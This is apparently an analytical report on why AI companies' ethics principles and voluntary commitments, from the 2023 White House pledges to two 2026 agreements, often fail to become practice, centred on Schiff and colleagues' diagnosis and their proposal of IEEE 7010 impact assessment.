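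More direct evidence comes from the commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. The eight commitments covered testing products before release, protecting AI models from theft and earning public trust. The companies said they would honor them until regulations on the same issues took effect. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so it excluded systems already on the market.

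*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies' public record against each commitment. On average, companies earned a little over half of the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst, averaging 17%, on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. The low average means that outsiders couldn't confirm a large part of what the companies had pledged, not that the companies broke half their promises. A firm with excellent security, for example, could score badly because it kept the details private. The wide spread between companies suggests that the same text can have quite different results depending on who signs it.

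Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should cooperate on national security.

Google openly withdrew this promise rather than secretly breaking it. The old list was unusually specific and very widely known, two features that Schiff's team associated with success. These helped the public notice the change but didn't prevent it. Follow-up can also undermine a commitment, because a company that regularly revises its principles has more chances to weaken them. None of the predictors directly measures how difficult a promise is to withdraw.

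### Two agreements from 2026

The predictors can also be applied to two recent agreements. Schiff's team wrote its lists years before either agreement, so the judgments below are this report's and not the team's findings.

The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed on November 9, 2026, does fairly well on reach. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organizations, and notes that others can still sign. The Dutch list includes Sierra Leone, a rare low-income signatory. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list.

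The Paris Call is more specific about some commitments than others. Developers promise mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a company plenty of room to decline. The signatories agree to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but they name no law and set no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and the text supports that complaint at least on enforcement.

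The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, has a narrower group of signatories and a clearer plan for monitoring. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports.

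External audits are the sort of costly scrutiny that Schiff and colleagues had in mind. But the auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and the accord creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely, so it does poorly on engagement with law.

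The accord's best feature so far is follow-up. The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. In early December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders can check whether a company hired an auditor on time, but to judge whether the audits make its models safer, they would also need to see what the auditors found and how the company responded.

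## Why do principles fail to become practice, and what could close the gap?

Schiff and four co-authors argue that principles often fail because of how organizations work, not only because companies are insincere. AI's effects are hard to foresee, no one is clearly responsible for them, and the people who think about ethics seldom work with the people who write the code. They propose impact assessment as a remedy. Their diagnosis is plausible and later research mostly supports it, but there is much less evidence that impact assessment works.

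Schiff and four colleagues first made the argument in a preprint, *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), and revised it for a journal as *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (2021). They start with what companies had published. The software firm Tieto said it was "committed to harness AI for good, for the planet and humankind", which gives engineers very little guidance. IBM, by contrast, gave its employees a set of recommended actions and questions. They accept that some of the vaguer companies may have published details elsewhere or still been working them out.

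### Five explanations

The preprint begins with the complexity of AI's effects. Engineers tend to think about a single product and the physical harm it might do, but many of AI's harms are social or economic and build up over time from many systems. Schiff and colleagues give the example of social media algorithms that steer people toward entertaining videos but also led to filter bubbles, which may foster political polarization and misinformation. A team could test such an algorithm for bias, explain how it works, protect its users' data and still miss this problem.

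Even when someone notices a problem, it may not be clear who should deal with it, which is called the "many hands" problem. Engineers may feel responsible for a product's quality and safety, managers for revenue, and both may expect the compliance staff to handle the rest. Ethicists often sit on advisory bodies with no real power over decisions. An engineer working on facial recognition for the police can reduce the system's racial bias with a technical fix, but that doesn't settle whether the police should use it at all, and it may be that no one in the company feels responsible for that question.

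Disciplines also define problems differently. A conscientious engineer who has to make a sentencing algorithm "fair" will choose a mathematical definition of fairness and apply it. Any choice involves a trade-off, because if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score can't be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of error equally often in both. The engineer may also overlook how the algorithm will be used. A judge may trust the score too much or too little, or care more about second chances than about accurate prediction, and an algorithm trained in one jurisdiction may work badly in another. Social scientists are more likely to see these problems, but Schiff and colleagues criticize them for making some proposals that are too vague to implement and others, such as changing the structure of capitalism, that are well beyond what an engineering team can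 do.

The fourth explanation is that there are too many tools. Jessica Morley and colleagues had counted 106 tools and methods for responsible AI by 2019, spread over seven stages of development from the business case to monitoring after release. Few had been tested enough to show which work best and where, and many came without usable instructions. A developer with limited time may pick whichever tool has the best documentation, probably one from a rich company or university, or give up and use none. Schiff and colleagues propose another framework, which is a slightly awkward answer to this problem, but they argue that an overarching one would help people choose among the narrower tools.

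Finally, companies often separate their technical and non-technical staff. An ethics board that meets the engineers only occasionally may ban a system that a small change would have fixed, or approve one whose risks it doesn't understand. The engineers don't hear how their colleagues weigh profit against social harm, so they can't consider those trade-offs when they design the next system.

The 2021 version gives six explanations. It treats the separation of teams as part of the many hands problem and adds two explanations, knowledge management and incentives. Software teams have routine ways to report a bug but often none to report an ethical concern, so what one employee learns may never reach the person who needs it. The preprint discussed companies' motives only in its introduction, while the journal article puts incentives first and calls them perhaps the most widely discussed explanation.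 Schiff and colleagues still prefer a charitable reading, in which a firm is a coalition of people with competing aims rather than a single cynical actor, though even on that reading delaying a product costs the firm money.

Adding incentives improves the argument, because a company can understand a harm and still profit from it. But the explanations come from existing literature and examples, and Schiff and colleagues did not interview developers or follow projects. They describe their list of explanations as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The list also doesn't show which obstacle matters most, and a company with a limited budget would want to know that.

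### The comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher in data ethics, gave a different account in his 2019 article *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt argued that medicine has four things AI development lacks. First, doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them a formal duty of care. Second, they have long-established professional norms. Third, they have tested methods for turning principles into clinical decisions. Fourth, they answer to courts and professional bodies, and can lose their licenses for serious misconduct. AI developers need no license, and they usually work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.

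The two accounts overlap on methods. Schiff and colleagues quote Mittelstadt's point that people can rarely deduce a rule from a principle without knowing the technology, its use and the local norms. The accounts differ more on what causes the gap. Most of the obstacles in the preprint are inside the organization, so better teams and procedures could remove them. If Mittelstadt is right, even a well-organized company would lack an outside body that could discipline its developers, who would still owe their first loyalty to their employer.

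I find Mittelstadt more convincing on why the gap persists, and Schiff and colleagues more useful to someone who has to start work on it inside a company. The 2021 article comes somewhat closer to Mittelstadt's view when it mentions that incentives could be improved through regulation, changes in social norms, and company structures that consider more than shareholders' returns.

### Six criteria for a remedy

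Schiff and colleagues think a good framework for responsible AI should be:

- Broad: it considers many kinds of social and economic effects, and helps developers decide which narrower tools they need.
- Operationalizable: it turns principles into particular actions at particular stages, and names the people responsible for them.
- Flexible: it suits different systems, uses and organizations.
- Iterative: the organization applies it repeatedly, including after release.
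- Guided: a moderately skilled person can use it from the documentation, and the public can see evidence that it works.
- Participatory: people from several disciplines contribute, and so do people whom the system may affect.

Schiff and colleagues consider impact assessment a promising way to meet these criteria, but they define it more strictly than usual. Some tools with that name only require developers to predict harms and follow good practice. Their definition also requires an organization to measure the system's effects once people use it.

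Their main example is IEEE 7010, which IEEE (2020) published that May. As a recommended practice, it is stronger than a guide but less strict than a full standard, and companies adopt it voluntarily. It defines well-being widely enough to include a thriving natural environment. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, in *IEEE 7010*, describe five activities:

1. The organization works out what the system is for, who may use it (including people it wasn't meant for), whom else it may affect, and what could go well or badly. It also asks those people. For a school product, they would include students, teachers, parents and administrators.
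2. It selects indicators of the likely effects and puts them on a dashboard, with a source and a reason for each.
3. It collects baseline data, then more data over time, from users, others affected and statistically similar people for comparison.
4. It analyzes the data and uses the results to improve the system.
5. It repeats the process, revising the indicators and methods as it learns.

For instance, if the first activity suggested that a delivery system might worsen air pollution, the company would choose an established pollution measure, record the level before launch and see whether it changed.

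Both the preprint and the paper on the standard divide the indicators into twelve domains but name only eleven: affect (positive and negative feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological well-being and work. The twelfth is probably satisfaction with life. *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development* (2019), an earlier paper by Schiff and others, mentions it alongside the other eleven, and an IEEE overview of well-being measures treats it separately from both affect and psychological well-being.

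### Changes to courses and teams

People have to learn to do such an assessment, but few courses taught anything close to it. Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues reviewed about 200 courses on AI, machine learning and data science in 2019. Just over one in ten mentioned ethics in the syllabus or course description, and those that did dealt mostly with bias, fairness and privacy. Schiff and colleagues want courses to teach impact assessment as a way to find a wider range of effects. They also want social science and humanities students to work directly with AI systems, in teams with engineers, instead of taking one or two introductory programming courses.

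They propose much the same for companies. A development team might include an ethnographer, a policy scholar or a philosopher, who would help carry out the assessment while the team builds the system. Schiff and colleagues also welcome "responsible AI champions" like Microsoft's, but warn that a champion shouldn't become one more specialist who works apart from the team. Everyone should learn some of the terms the other specialists use, for example by practicing on invented cases or by trying to find ways a system could fail.

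This is sensible advice for the separation of teams and disciplines, but it does less for the many hands problem. Even if a philosopher on the team spots a harm earlier, someone still needs the authority to stop the release.

### The forest example

To show how an assessment might work, Schiff and colleagues imagine a company whose AI system analyzes satellite and drone images and recommends planting trees where they could store the most carbon. The goal is worthwhile, but the images don't show everything people use the land for. Indigenous people may hunt and gather plants there, local businesses may depend on timber or farming, and conservationists may want to protect an endangered species. If the company ignores these groups, they may refuse to cooperate or actively resist the planting, and the project could miss even its carbon target.

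In an assessment, the company would first list these possible effects and consult landowners, scientists, officials, conservation groups, businesses and Indigenous communities. It would then look beyond its original measures, such as forest area as a share of total land. Schiff and colleagues suggest several indicators from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. These include the number of people who need treatment for neglected tropical diseases, economic losses from disasters relative to global GDP and, in the preprint, the share of cities where residents regularly take part in planning.

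The company could use the results to change its model, for example by adding disease or disaster risk as a constraint or another target. Some interests are hard to quantify, so the preprint also proposes a governance board of the affected groups. The company would show the board its recommended sites, and the board would comment on how well they suit wildlife and existing land uses. The journal version omits the board.

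Schiff and colleagues make clear that AI is used in forestry, but that the company's actions and the choice of indicators are hypothetical. One weakness of the illustration is that none of the three new indicators measures Indigenous land use or endangered species, the interests that the carbon model most obviously missed. The indicators are also on the wrong scale, since one planting project won't noticeably change disaster losses as a share of global GDP, and its effect on urban planning would be hard to find. The company would have to adapt the national indicators to smaller groups, which IEEE 7010 allows.

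Even with better indicators, someone would still have to weigh the tradeoffs. Suppose one site would store 1,000 tons of carbon and another 800, but planting on the first would close off a community's hunting ground. An assessment could identify that loss, but someone would have to decide whether storing an extra 200 tons justifies it. The board in the preprint's example could offer feedback, but the company would apparently make the final decision. The journal version drops the board, which was the part of the example that came closest to sharing power.

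### Would impact assessment work?

When Schiff and colleagues described IEEE 7010 in 2020, there were no examples or case studies of its use, and the standard's own examples of organizations applying it were hypothetical. The framework so far didn't meet the part of the "guided" criterion that calls for public evidence of effectiveness. Gupta (2021), in a summary of *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, welcomed the ideas and said the next step was to see whether they worked in practice.

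Some later work recommends the standard or builds on it. *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (2024) repeats several of the explanations for the gap and suggests IEEE 7010 for AI companions, which might weaken users' social ties or make them too dependent. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* plans workshops and proposals for further standards. This work shows continued interest, but not that an assessment improved any product. In August 2026, *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, still called for basic measurements of this kind, such as asking consenting users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation.

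Several of the people who recommend IEEE 7010 helped write it. They disclose this and point to alternatives from the Canadian government and the research institute AI Now. Their argument could still be right, but their involvement is a good reason to want someone else to test IEEE 7010.

Schiff and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that guidance is the hardest criterion to meet. An assessment may reveal that a chatbot makes people lonelier, but there is no table that matches each harm to a technical fix, and they doubt that anyone could write a complete one. They recommend guidance for particular sectors and types of system instead. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, from 2024, describes an example from healthcare, intended to help hospitals avoid AI tools that worsen health inequities. HEAAL's developers drew on case studies and a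 workshop with 77 people from ten healthcare organizations and four partners. HEAAL is far narrower than IEEE 7010, which is probably why it can be more practical.

Measurement is also difficult. If users of an app become less happy over a year, the app may not be the cause. A comparison group helps, but people who choose an app may differ from those who don't. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues admit this but argue that organizations should refine their methods in good faith rather than give up. A company may also improve the indicator instead of what it is meant to measure. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, acknowledge this risk and present assessment as a complement to other methods.

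The most serious objection is that an ethics team can complete all five activities and find that a product harms people, but an executive can still release it. IEEE 7010 leaves most of the response to the organization. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues reply that following a voluntary standard can reduce a company's legal liability, help it win government contracts and prepare it for future laws. They also ask governments to regulate AI's effects on well-being. Havrda and Rakova go further by proposing that governments and civil rights groups join developers in testing and monitoring systems. Outsiders would make bad results harder to hide, but only if the company gave them access and they could publish what they found.

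### What later research found

*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (2023) is the broadest study of the method. It started with 181 documents and identified 38 as impact assessments, which had some similarities but differed in content, structure and implementation. The reviewers concluded that impact assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. Schiff and colleagues had a larger role in mind, since they wanted organizations to measure effects and act on them.

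More companies have tried auditing, a related practice. For *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing* (2025), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people involved in audits across seven countries. The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and tended to lack strong stakeholder involvement, measures of success and public reporting. Auditors also struggled with ambiguous rules, scarce staff and the competing demands of different departments. These findings support much of the earlier diagnosis, especially on narrow attention and divided teams. But they give less reason for optimism about the remedy, because audits often lacked the breadth and participation that Schiff and colleagues want from an assessment. The interviews can show how these problems arise, but 34 are too few to establish how common the problems are.

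Schiff also worked with Ganesh and Anderson on a 2025 study of radiology that explores the emergence of "grassroots" AI governance, which doesn't have to start with a company's principles or an outside standard. Radiology is an interesting test of Mittelstadt's comparison because the people using AI there already belong to a profession with patients, licenses and shared norms.

Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviewed the literature and identified four common barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of AI work into separate modules and suppliers, and organizational culture. Ruster mapped these barriers onto four zones where people can intervene in a system. The barriers appeared in all four zones, but technical approaches did not cover them all. This supports Schiff and colleagues' view that more software tools alone won't close the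 gap, though a literature review can't measure how much each barrier matters.

Ruster's point about modules and suppliers also shows a limit of the mixed teams that Schiff and colleagues recommend. One company may train a model, a second may build a product with it, and a third may use that product to screen job applicants. The engineers and ethicists at the first company could be an excellent team and still never meet an applicant.
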